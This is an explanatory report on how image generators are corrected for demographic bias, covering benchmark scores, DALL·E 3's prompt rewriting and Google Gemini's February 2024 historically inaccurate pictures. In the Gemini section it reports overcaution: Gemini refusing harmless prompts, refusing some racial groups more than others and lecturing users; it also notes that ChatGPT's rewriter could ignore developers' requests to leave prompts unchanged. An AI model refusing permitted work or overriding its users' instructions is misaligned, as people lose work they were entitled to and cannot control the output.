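The manifestation factor compares a model's results for opposite prompts. Showing too many white people for both "rich" and "poor" counts as ignorance and lowers the factor. Showing too many for "rich" and too few for "poor" counts as discrimination and raises it. A value of 50 is neutral. All three corrections reduced the factor, fine-tuning most of all, but none brought it down to 50. The paper concludes that the tendency to discriminate persists and that the methods have "limited efficacy".

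The results are better than that verdict suggests. PreciseDebias closed about half of the gap between 86.64 and 100, while fine-tuning closed 42% and Fair Diffusion 19%. PreciseDebias and fine-tuning also scored higher than all eight uncorrected models, including some much newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team call the improvement from PreciseDebias "substantial" elsewhere in the paper.

The score itself is also hard to interpret. For each attribute it compares the mix in the pictures, p, with a target mix, q:

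S = ½ · (cos(p, q) + 1)

The cosine is 1 when the two mixes are identical and 0 when they have no group in common. Shares cannot be negative, so S never falls below 0.5, and very skewed output can still score well. If the target is half men and half women, a model that draws only men gets (0.707 + 1) ÷ 2, or 85.4 out of 100. A rise from 86 to 93 may therefore reflect a bigger change in the pictures than it seems to.

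More importantly, the target for occupations is the US workforce, whereas Fair Diffusion and fairness fine-tuning normally aim for equal shares. For nurses, 87.8% of whom are women in the US, the formula gives:

| Pictures of "a nurse" | Score for gender |
|---|---|
| 87.8% women | 100 |
| Only women | 99.5 |
| Half women, half men | 89.9 |

A method that worked exactly as intended would lose about ten points here, while a model that never drew a male nurse would lose almost none. Part of the "limited efficacy" therefore comes from a disagreement about the goal, though this doesn't affect every prompt, because the benchmark uses world-population figures for the others.

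### Why the results disagree

Unified Concept Editing was not in BiasIG's comparison, but two other teams re-tested it. Their figures for gender were much worse than the original ones:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, 35 professions | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Shen and colleagues, 50 occupations | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Kim and colleagues, 6 professions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

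The first two rows are directly comparable because, for two groups and an even target, the deviation Gandikota and colleagues measured is the same quantity as the bias score Shen and colleagues used. Both tests started at 0.67, but the method removed two thirds of the skew in one and an eighth in the other. In the third test, it left the model slightly more skewed than before.

One possible reason for the difference is the choice of occupations. Gandikota and colleagues' procedure adjusts each listed profession until the test pictures look balanced, and they reported results for professions they had adjusted. They also used CLIP both to tune the model and to grade it, so their results would not reveal any mistakes CLIP makes. The teams that re-tested the method used other classifiers. These teams were also promoting their own methods, so they had less reason to get the best results from a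 competing one.

The correction's effect also depends on how prompts are worded. Shen and colleagues trained their model on a single pattern, "a photo of the face of a" followed by the occupation. With that pattern, the jointly corrected model had a gender bias of 0.16. With 40 more naturally worded prompts from LAION, such as one for an oil painting of a philosopher reading, it was 0.32. Racial bias rose more sharply, from 0.09 to 0.30, not far below the original model's 0.39 on the LAION prompts. A benchmark with thousands of prompts about relationships and personal qualities differs even more from the training pattern.

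Papers also differ in which attributes they measure. The large test of Fair Diffusion covered only gender, while BiasIG averages results for sex, race and age. A method that fixes gender and leaves the rest unchanged would score very well on the first kind of test but only moderately on the second. The fine-tuned model that showed fewer old people would lose points for age in BiasIG, but its developers' main comparison doesn't include age.

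Averaging each attribute separately can also hide problems. Suppose a generator draws 50 white men and 50 Black women. The images show equal numbers of men and women, and of white and Black people, but no white women or Black men. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that a model can be fair on each attribute and still unfair on combinations of them. Shen and colleagues measured such combinations directly, but BiasIG's overall score and the separate gender and race entropies in *Embedding Arithmetic* do not measure them.

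BiasIG found a related side effect in SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL. For "tennis player", 51% of the pictures showed women. Adding a race to the prompt changed this to 56% for white players, 40% for Black players, 35% for East Asian players and 22% for South Asian players. A correction that added these four labels equally often would improve the racial mix but reduce the share of women to about 38%. The team treat this as a risk for prompt-based methods in general, and do not report how often PreciseDebias causes it.

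Lian and colleagues point out that removing gender information from a text vector can also harm prompts that name a group, such as "a male doctor" or "a female doctor". BiasIG has thousands of prompts that could test this, but the team reported results on them only for the uncorrected models. The scores for open prompts also don't show whether a method overcorrects, the problem that made Google's Gemini notorious in February 2024.

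Changing a model to reduce bias can also affect other aspects of its images. Shen and colleagues found that their corrected images matched the prompt as well as the originals did, by a CLIP-based score. Kim and colleagues found the same for Text Embedding Steering. When Unified Concept Editing was used to remove artists' styles, removing 100 styles did little damage, but removing 500 made images much worse, even for unrelated prompts. Correcting 35 professions is a far smaller intervention, and combining it with the removal of 100 styles and of nudity raised the gender deviation only from 0.22 to 0.27.

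Smith and colleagues conclude that the field needs a standard mitigation benchmark that simultaneously measures bias reduction against a stated target, image quality, fidelity to the prompt, performance on unseen concepts and harmful side effects. BiasIG measures bias reduction well and side effects to a limited extent. Smith and colleagues also report that the code for some important methods is unavailable, so no one can run the comparison. The evidence so far indicates that these methods can greatly reduce skew for simple prompts about occupations, but a method's result on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

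### Commercial use and open-weight models

There is little public evidence that companies use these methods in their products. Friedrich and colleagues proposed that Fair Diffusion could run automatically inside a company's API, but none of the papers describes a commercial service that has adopted its method. OpenAI has announced reweighted training data and prompt rewriting for DALL·E 2, not edits of this kind. But companies disclose little about how they train and adjust their models, so some may use similar techniques.

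Companies also have practical reasons to prefer prompt rewriting. It works with any image model, whereas fine-tuning must be repeated for each new one, and it adds no calculations to the denoising steps. On BiasIG, the best of the three corrections was a form of prompt rewriting, so changing the model would not necessarily give better results. Shen and colleagues note that developers routinely fine-tune language models to behave in socially acceptable ways, but that this step has received much less attention for image generators.

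Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use these corrections. Shen and colleagues released theirs as adaptors, small files that a user loads on top of the original model, which otherwise keeps its original skew. Fair Diffusion and the 2026 methods are extra code that runs during generation, which a user can delete or never install. Gandikota and colleagues similarly note that people with the code can easily switch off the filters that block explicit images in Stable Diffusion, and they present editing the weights as harder to circumvent.

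That is true only if the edited version is the only one in circulation. Millions of people could download the original Stable Diffusion before these papers appeared, and a developer cannot recall those copies. Even if a developer released only a corrected model, users could fine-tune it again on skewed pictures. They could also use the tools to increase bias. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the same method that balances a set of firefighters can make it entirely male.

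Optional corrections answer one complaint about OpenAI's hidden words, because users can choose the target, inspect it and switch the correction off. Friedrich and colleagues consider this a strength, since it returns some control from a few large companies to the people making the pictures. But users who have never thought about skew are unlikely to install a correction, so they will keep getting the model's defaults.

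## October 2023: ChatGPT rewrites prompts for DALL·E 3

OpenAI continued to rewrite users' prompts for its next image generator, DALL·E 3, but now let users read the rewritten version. DALL·E 3 launched for ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise users on 19 October 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). Users typed a request to ChatGPT, which expanded it into a longer prompt for DALL·E 3.

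### Why DALL·E 3 needed long prompts

Besides demographics, the rewriting had to do with how DALL·E 3 was trained. Captions from the web often name only the main subject of a picture, and some are advertisements or jokes. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI built a program to write long, detailed captions for its training pictures. In tests on smaller models, a higher share of these captions always gave better results, so the team trained DALL·E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones.

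A model trained this way does less well with a prompt of three or four words than with a long description, so the team had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, expand short prompts first. On DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts, an automatic judge rated 70.4% of DALL·E 3's pictures correct with the original prompts and 81.0% with the expanded ones.

The instructions that Betker and colleagues published for rewriting prompts ask for descriptions of 15 to 80 words and don't mention race or gender. But in their worked example, "a man holding a sword" becomes "a pale figure with long white hair" in a dark forest. Expanding a prompt about a person tends to specify the person's appearance, whether or not anyone is trying to change the demographic mix.

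### From "a portrait of a veterinarian" to a picture

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for "a portrait of a veterinarian". Automatic checks look for breaches of OpenAI's policies, and ChatGPT can refuse the request. If it accepts, it expands the request into a more detailed prompt. Because the user has not stated a gender or race, ChatGPT may add them. In this invented example, the prompt might become "a middle-aged South Asian woman in a white coat, examining a puppy in a sunlit clinic". DALL·E 3 draws that description, and another program checks the picture before the user sees it.

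In its system card, OpenAI calls adding such details "grounding". The same step replaces the names of public figures and brands with general descriptions, so a request for LeBron James as a jockey became one for "a professional basketball player". The system card also shows two rows of pictures for the veterinarian prompt. ChatGPT had added details to the scenes in both, but OpenAI made the second row after changing ChatGPT's instructions to reduce bias. The first row shows people who look white, female and young, which OpenAI considered the model's default.

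GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt that developers sent to DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API. Developers could not turn this off, according to OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?*. The API returned the new wording in a field called "revised_prompt". Microsoft, which offered the model on its Azure cloud service, wrote in *Prompt transformation* that the aim was "more diverse and higher-quality images".

Developers could ask the rewriter to leave a prompt unchanged, but the language model might not follow the request. A post in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's suggested wording, which includes "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". OpenAI had answered the complaint that it hid the added words, but users still had no reliable way to refuse them.

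### Changing the instructions before launch

OpenAI acted on demographic bias in DALL·E 3 before the public launch, whereas it had added DALL·E 2's system-level mitigation more than three months after that model's first release. It gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small number of users on ChatGPT and Discord, and found that the people in their pictures were mainly white, young and female. OpenAI then adjusted ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe a more varied set of people.

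The alpha test gave OpenAI data on real use, but a count of users' pictures reflects both the model's skew and what users asked for. If many users asked for young women, the pictures would show young women even if the model had no skew. The count may also have understated the majority's share, because OpenAI counted each attribute only once per picture. A picture of four white people and one Black person would add one to each group.

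DALL·E 3's gender skew was toward women, whereas outside audits of DALL·E 2 had found mostly men in most jobs. A rule that simply added women would have helped correct the older model's skew but worsened DALL·E 3's.

OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting system. Half used ChatGPT's original instructions and half used the tuned ones. In some versions, a second language model, either GPT-4 or a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-3.5, then rewrote ChatGPT's prompt again.

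| Second rewriting model | Score with original instructions | Score with tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing "latency, performance, and user experience trade-offs". Tuning the instructions had raised that version's score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 16.3-point gain achieved by the best version. Adding a second model without any tuning would have raised the score more than tuning alone.

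The scores are averages over several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and the company warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 does not mean that 64% of pictures, or of sets of pictures, were diverse, and a gain of 13 points does not necessarily change the pictures four times as much as a gain of 3 points. But the ranking is clear, and OpenAI chose the lowest-scoring of the three tuned versions.

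There were plausible reasons for the choice. A second model makes every user wait longer, including those requesting images without people, and another rewrite could change what the user meant. But OpenAI did not publish the delay in seconds or any measure of user experience, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. OpenAI described the configuration as the initial one and may have changed it later.

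### Checking prompts and counting people

The demographic evaluation measured whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions it added each group. The mix in the finished pictures can differ from the mix in the prompts.

Suppose that 100 users ask for a veterinarian. ChatGPT adds a gender to 60 of the prompts, "woman" to 30 and "man" to 30, and DALL·E 3 left to itself would draw a woman nine times out of ten. (All of these numbers are invented.)

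| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts that ChatGPT modified | 60% |
| Women among the genders it added | 50% |
| Women in the finished pictures | 30 + (0.9 × 40) = 66% |

The proportions in the text are perfect, but two thirds of the veterinarians are women. A reader would be able to spot the problem from the first row only if they also knew the model's own skew.

The image model can also misapply the words in a prompt. In an example from OpenAI, the prompt describes a concert where a woman plays the violin beside a man playing the guitar. Calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt gave no race for her. Calling him African did not affect her in the same way. Checking the prompts would not reveal this error, because each contains one racial label, applied to the right person.

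Checking text is a sensible way for a developer to test dozens of instructions. It is quick, and it avoids guessing a person's race from a face, which human annotators often disagree about. It can also reveal labels in prompts that should not have any, which a count of faces would miss.

In its launch announcement, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI wrote that it had taken steps "to improve demographic representation across generated images". The support for this claim is weaker because the system card has a count of pictures by race and gender from the alpha test but no matching count for the launched system. OpenAI published race and gender measurements of the launched system's pictures only in 2025. For some other risks, OpenAI did count pictures before and after its changes. On 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures, for example, the share of pictures that showed one fell from 2.5%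 to zero.

### Unwanted additions

OpenAI warned in its system card that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and conflict with what a user wants. In early versions, ChatGPT tended to add too much, sometimes putting people into scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that are not human. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens in a picture of tiny potato kings and their palace.

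When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, both the man's ethnicity and the blurred background changed. A label meant only to vary the people in a set of pictures could therefore also change the country where the scene appears to be set.

In November 2023, some users thought DALL·E 3 was adding ethnic labels to cartoons. They posted pictures containing garbled versions of the words "ethnically ambiguous", including one from a user who had asked for a meme in which people point swords at Homer Simpson. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* collects the posts, some of which blame DALL·E 3's efforts to counter racial bias. That explanation is plausible given the results of the sign experiments on DALL·E 2, but the evidence for it is users' screenshots.

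*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that measured how much rewriting can hinder a user who has a particular picture in mind. In December 2023, the team asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a target picture. The team randomly assigned them to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its normal rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction not to alter the prompt, and the participants did not know that a system might be changing their words.

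Jahani and colleagues scored each result by its similarity to the target. With rewriting mostly suppressed, DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2. With rewriting on, it scored only 0.0069 higher, so the rewriting removed an estimated 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

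Expansion made more pictures correct on DrawBench, but OpenAI had told the automatic judge there to ignore any objects that the prompt didn't mention, so adding a Filipino man to a picture of potatoes would not have lowered the score. In the experiment, every invented detail could take the picture further from the target. Most users' needs probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The targets were also images such as marketing pictures and architectural photographs, so the 58% loss reflects rewriting in general, and the words about race and gender may account for little of it.

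Rewriting can also add stereotypes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of people from 206 countries doing five everyday things, such as cooking or jogging. The rewriter added the word "diverse" most often. "Traditional" was also near the top, and it appeared in 88% of the rewritten cooking prompts. The word was in half of the prompts that produced pictures of people in traditional dress, compared with 17% of the others.

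That doesn't prove that the word led DALL·E 3 to draw traditional dress. In cooking scenes, which had the most traditional dress, the word may describe the meal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose prompts Alsudais did not analyse, put people in traditional dress in 26% of its pictures, compared with 31% for DALL·E 3. Still, the language model may have been adding one stereotype while following an instruction meant to counter another.

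### Tests after the launch

Jeremy Baum and John Villasenor of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, about five months after its launch. They published the results in *Rendering misrepresentation* with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, on 17 April. Their key prompt was "a successful person". All 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young, usually in a suit in an office tower.

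They also read the 20 rewritten prompts, which described tailored suits, luxury watches and views of the city but never mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. The rewriter had added the stereotype about offices, while the image model had determined the demographics. If the rewriter had specified a gender at random each time, and the image model had followed it, the chance of 20 men in a row would have been about one in a million. But 20 pictures are too few to show that the model never drew anyone else. If 14% of its successful people had been women, older or not white, the chance of a run like this would still have been about one in 20.

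Small differences in wording affected the rewriter's output. For "a group of rich people", it wrote a prompt describing "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but for "rich people" it did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little. Baum and Villasenor concluded that "a group of" seemed to trigger what amounted to a diversity filter. Even with that phrase, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a mix of skin tones, and people with Asian ancestry were notably lacking. A rewritten prompt that mentions diversity can therefore still produce uniform pictures.

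OpenAI may have changed the instructions after October 2023, so these tests don't necessarily describe the system it launched. They do show that, by spring 2024, the rewriting was failing on an ordinary underspecified prompt.

Other tests of DALL·E 3 found a different skew. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, had human annotators label the gender of people in its pictures. They compared pictures of one person with pictures of two, in which one person had a job stereotyped as male and the other a job stereotyped as female. They report their results as a score, the percentage of people who match the stereotype minus the percentage who don't. Converted into shares of women, the results are:

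| Type of job | One person | Two people | Two people, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped as male | 65% | 25% | 51% |
| Stereotyped as female | 75% | 73% | 53% |

Pictures of one person showed mostly women, even in jobs stereotyped as male, which fits the female skew that OpenAI saw in its alpha test. When a CEO and an assistant appeared in the same picture, gender stereotypes returned, which an audit of single portraits would have missed. It isn't clear from the counts whether ChatGPT left the two people's genders out of the rewritten prompts or assigned them stereotypically.

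The last column shows the effect of a correction that Wan and Chang designed. A language model checks the finished pictures for bias, and DALL·E 3 generates them again with the model's feedback added to the prompt. The ordinary fairness instructions they tried could overcorrect and create the opposite stereotype. Checking the pictures avoided most of this, but generating them again adds much more delay than the second rewrite that OpenAI had decided against.

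*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that the people DALL·E 3 depicted at work were predominantly Asian, and mostly female in several jobs. Adding the researchers' own diversity instructions changed the CEOs to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white, but made every CEO and every software engineer a woman.

The same product drew only white men for "a successful person" in 2024 and mostly Asian people for a set of occupations in 2025. Changes to the system may explain part of the difference. The prompts may also explain part of it, because a rewriter that adds a gender and race to "a CEO" may leave "a successful person" unchanged. Researchers can no longer compare the two prompts through OpenAI's API, because the company removed DALL·E 3 from it on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck.

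## February 2024: Gemini produces historically false images

On 22 February 2024 Google stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from making pictures of people, three weeks after giving it an image generator. Users had asked for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers, American Founding Fathers and popes, and received pictures of Black, Asian and Native American people, some of them women. This is the best-known case of overcorrection. A milder case occurred in 2022, when DALL·E 2 generated female Super Marios.

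### From launch to pause

According to Google's release notes, the launch was on 1 February, when the chatbot was still called Bard, and the name changed to Gemini on 8 February. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a successor to the model that Google had withheld in 2022 partly because of its biases. In the launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, Google promised "wide-ranging visuals" and described limits on violent, offensive and sexual content and on pictures of named people. The post did not mention any effort to vary the people shown.

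Complaints spread in the week of 19 February. Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a former Google employee wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and posted the results of requests for Swedish and American women. Other users then tried historical groups. One widely shared post showed four portraits of "a Founding Father of America", including a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. A colleague of Robertson's asked for "a German soldier from 1943" and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson's request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922.

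Google responded on 21 February that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark" on history. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would keep varying the people in open-ended pictures, such as someone walking a dog, and would tune the system further for historical ones (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The pause came the next morning, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologized the day after.

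On Monday 26 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $90 billion in market value. Albergotti (2024), writing in the newsletter Semafor Tech, attributes the fall to the affair. On Tuesday Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that he promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more thorough testing. By then users were also complaining about Gemini's written answers, such as one that declined to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, so both the note and the fall in value concerned more than images.

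Nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini produced the false images. People tend to post surprising results, so screenshots show that the failure happened but can't be used to estimate how often. Before the pause, a reporter for The Washington Post (2024) asked Gemini for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an influencer, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got images of white people. Robertson got almost exclusively white men for "the Founding Fathers" on 21 February, although Google may already have begun changing the system.

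### The two faults Google named

In the apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show people of more than one ethnicity for requests such as one for football players. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

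Users encountered both faults. Ross Douthat's New York Times column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) described reports that Gemini refused requests for images of groups specified as white but not of groups of other races, and lectured people about "harmful stereotypes" when they asked for a Norman Rockwell image. The desktop version refused to show Robertson a Nazi-era German soldier or a 19th-century American president.

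Raghavan did not explain what the tuning consisted of. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to The Washington Post. Google might have added ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might have made ten pictures, ranked those with darker skin higher and displayed the top four. Ranking could easily change the mix of chefs, but it could produce a Black soldier of 1943 only if one was already among the ten pictures. Prompt rewriting does not have this limit. Gemini also introduced Robertson's senators as "diverse", a word that was not in the request, which suggests rewriting, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributes the results to it.

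Raghavan's account explains why Gemini might refuse harmless prompts in general, but not why it would refuse prompts for images of white people more often than prompts for images of other groups. A simple way to test for this difference would have been to send the same request a few hundred times with each racial label and count the refusals, but the published complaints contain no such count.

### Why the target must depend on the prompt

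The prompt rewriting that OpenAI described in 2022 used one set of weights, based on the world's population, for every prompt it changed. Gemini's false images show why a single target distribution cannot work. A system needs q(g | prompt), the share of group g that suits the prompt.

Suppose a system adds a gender and a race to every prompt. It picks one of two genders and one of four racial labels (white, Black, East Asian and South Asian), all equally likely, and the images always match the added words.

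| Prompt | What it settles | Suitable target | Pictures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Neither gender nor race | Women and men of several races | 100% |
| "a 1943 German soldier" | Both, through the date and the army | Almost all white men | ½ × ¼ = 12.5% |
| "a white veterinarian with a dog" | Race, in so many words | White women and white men | 25% |

In a set of four soldiers, an average of three and a half would be historically inaccurate. Rewriting fewer prompts would not solve the problem. If the system left half of the prompts unchanged, and the model drew only white men for those, 56% of the soldiers would be historically accurate, but all four in a set would be accurate only about 10% of the time. This would also halve the correction for images of doctors.

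A program that searches prompts for racial words can handle the request for a white veterinarian. It finds "white", leaves race alone and varies only gender. It finds no racial word in "a 1943 German soldier", where readers infer race from what they know about the German army. DALL·E 2's detector had the same problem with Super Mario.

Since a system can never be certain what a prompt leaves open, it also has to weigh two kinds of mistake. Let r be the probability that the prompt leaves race open, C_u the cost of leaving a skewed picture uncorrected and C_o the cost of an overcorrected one. Adding a racial label is worthwhile only if:

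r · C_u > (1 − r) · C_o, or r > C_o / (C_o + C_u)

If a false historical picture is four times as harmful as a stereotyped one, the system should add a demographic label only when it is at least 80% sure that the prompt leaves race open. The prompt "a doctor" easily meets that threshold, but the soldier prompt does not.

Some of the disputed prompts fall in between. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered contenders were Black men from African countries. An image of a future pope could therefore vary in race but not in gender. The newspaper also cited archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, so the right share of Black people in images of "a Viking" may be small but not zero.

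"An American woman" is a different case because American women are racially diverse. If the system used the world's population as its target, most of the women would look Asian. Under the four equal labels above, 32% of sets of four would contain no white woman (0.75⁴). A screenshot of four American women who are not white could therefore come from a rule that treats all races alike, though that rule would represent the US population poorly.

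### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues measured the problem on two other generators, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

The DoFaiR benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry lists a historical event, a group of participants and the races or genders among them. The researchers had GPT-4o propose events and groups, searched Wikipedia for passages about who took part, and had GPT-4o label the groups from those passages. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

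The team then asked each generator for the faces of representative participants, with and without either of two diversity instructions. In one, the team specified that the people should be "from diverse racial groups", and in the other, it asked the model to imagine that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin colour or race. An automatic classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories.

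The main accuracy score asks, for each of the seven races, whether the picture is right to include it or leave it out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven answers are right, or 71%. These are the results for race on DALL·E 3, averaged over the two instructions, with the team's diversity measure converted into a number of racial groups:

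| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| With "think step by step" | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| With facts recalled by a language model | 63.5% | 1.7 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 1.0 |

The instructions lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, or about 0.6 more wrong answers out of seven per picture. On Stable Diffusion 2 the loss was about four points. The paper's more dramatic headline figures are relative changes: divergence from the true level of diversity rose 181.66% and accuracy fell 11.03%. The first figure is the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender, which started from a small value. One of the gender results for DALL·E 3 is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which suggests a copying error. With the other instruction,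 gender accuracy on DALL·E 3 fell from 78.4% to 69.7%.

The repair searches Wikipedia for the group's demographic make-up before DALL·E 3 draws the image. A language model summarises the results and adds factual instructions to the prompt. This more than recovered the lost accuracy on race and brought accuracy on gender back to 79.3%. Telling the language model to reason first, without the search, did nearly as well on race as giving no diversity instruction, but failed on gender. In some cases the model's reasoning included the fact that only men had taken part, followed by a plan to change that because the prompt asked for diversity.

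The study may overstate how well the retrieval method would work in a product. The method searches Wikipedia with the same procedure that supplied the benchmark's answers, so an error copied from Wikipedia would be scored as correct. Every prompt is also historical, so a system that stopped varying people's demographics altogether would score well.

Even without a diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 got more than a third of the answers wrong. OpenAI's API rewrites every prompt, so it may have added demographic words to some of the uninstructed ones. But Stable Diffusion 2, which has no such rewriting, had almost the same accuracy without the instruction (63.7%), and much of the error probably comes from the models' lack of historical information or from the classifier.

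A later benchmark, from *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025), has 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 that settle gender, such as "pope", and 20 that settle race, such as "samurai". It measures precision, the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, and recall, the share of the groups fitting the prompt that are shown. Images of Roman legionaries who look European, African and East Asian would have a precision of one third on race if only the European-looking ones fit the prompt. Images of CEOs who are all men would have perfect precision on gender but a recall of one half.

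The team applied a simplified Fair Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 3.5, pushing every picture towards a random group whatever the prompt. Precision fell, as expected. They then added a first step in which a language model judged several times which attributes each prompt leaves open, and they used the majority answer. With that step, both Fair Diffusion and prompt rewriting varied the farmers but changed the popes much less often, and rewriting did best on both scores. The test used only sixty prompts, and the team acknowledge that their labels simplify, but it is still good evidence that a developer can correct bias in pictures of "a doctor" without falsifying pictures of "a pope".

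### Bias, poor engineering or "undercorrection"

Many critics saw the pictures as bias against white people. Elon Musk called them "racist and anti-civilizational", as Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports. Douthat argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description, not an insult, and saw the pictures as expressing a worldview that also influenced Gemini's written answers. For example, Gemini would write an argument for having no children, but not for having a large family. The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he could understand companies' sensitivity about imagined scenes, but that many of these pictures were about actual history. He quoted George Orwell on the falsifying of records. An unnamed former Google researcher told The Free Press, as quoted in Mind Matters (2024), that the model was "just a reflection of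 the people who trained it".

The reported refusals are the best evidence for this reading. If Gemini drew a couple specified as Black and refused to draw one specified as white, it treated the two unequally, whatever Google intended. The false historical pictures are weaker evidence, because they could be produced without hostility to anyone. Wan and colleagues tested two instructions, neither of which mentions white people, and adding one was enough to make OpenAI's model draw the Founding Fathers with a false racial mix. Albergotti likewise blamed botched guardrails rather than Google's progressive culture, since most companies add diversity to their models' output in some way.

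In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Thao Phan argued that the critics had mistaken a brittle technical fix for a conspiracy, and that their reaction expressed older fears of white people being replaced. That may be true of some critics, but Robertson found that others supported Google's aim, including a person who had posted the images of soldiers and objected only to the lack of nuance. The critics' motives also don't affect whether Gemini refused to depict some groups more often than others.

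Mitchell thought Google's aim was right but its engineering was poor, and argued in TIME that the company had taken a "one size fits all" approach. Ethical practice, in Mitchell's view, would have started by listing the ways people were likely to use the product, including for historical pictures. The developers had foreseen that the model would show too many white people in neutral or positive scenes, but had not built anything to tell whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one. Mitchell guessed that the people best at anticipating such uses had too little power inside the company.

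Mitchell had reasons to think badly of Google, which had fired her, but people with very different interests gave similar diagnoses. (Google said it fired her for violating its code of conduct, according to TIME.) Google's co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reports. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in time. The later experiments support these diagnoses, since checking the prompt first removes much of the error.

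This explanation accounts for the pictures better than for the refusals. Google's public explanation doesn't include Gemini's instructions, its rules for refusing or the results of Google's tests before launch, and one would need these to find out whether anyone chose to treat requests for images of white people differently.

Offert and Phan reject the word "overcorrection" and call the pictures an "undercorrection". Image generators over-represent white people partly because real institutions excluded everyone else and left archives full of white faces. A picture of a nineteenth-century Senate with Black and Native American women in it hides that injustice, which prompt rewriting was supposed to address. It shows a world that would never have needed the rewriting. Robertson, who does not oppose varied pictures in general, made a similar point about the senators.

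The argument explains why the pictures could offend people who had no sympathy with Musk. Counting faces can't confirm or refute it, because it concerns the purpose of a correction. It also applies beyond Gemini's mistakes. Retrieving facts would make the images of the Senate show white men again, but an evenly mixed set of present-day CEOs also hides exclusion, and Offert and Phan had already criticised DALL·E 2 for concealing racial injustice in this way. They do not say which mix of CEOs a generator should show instead.

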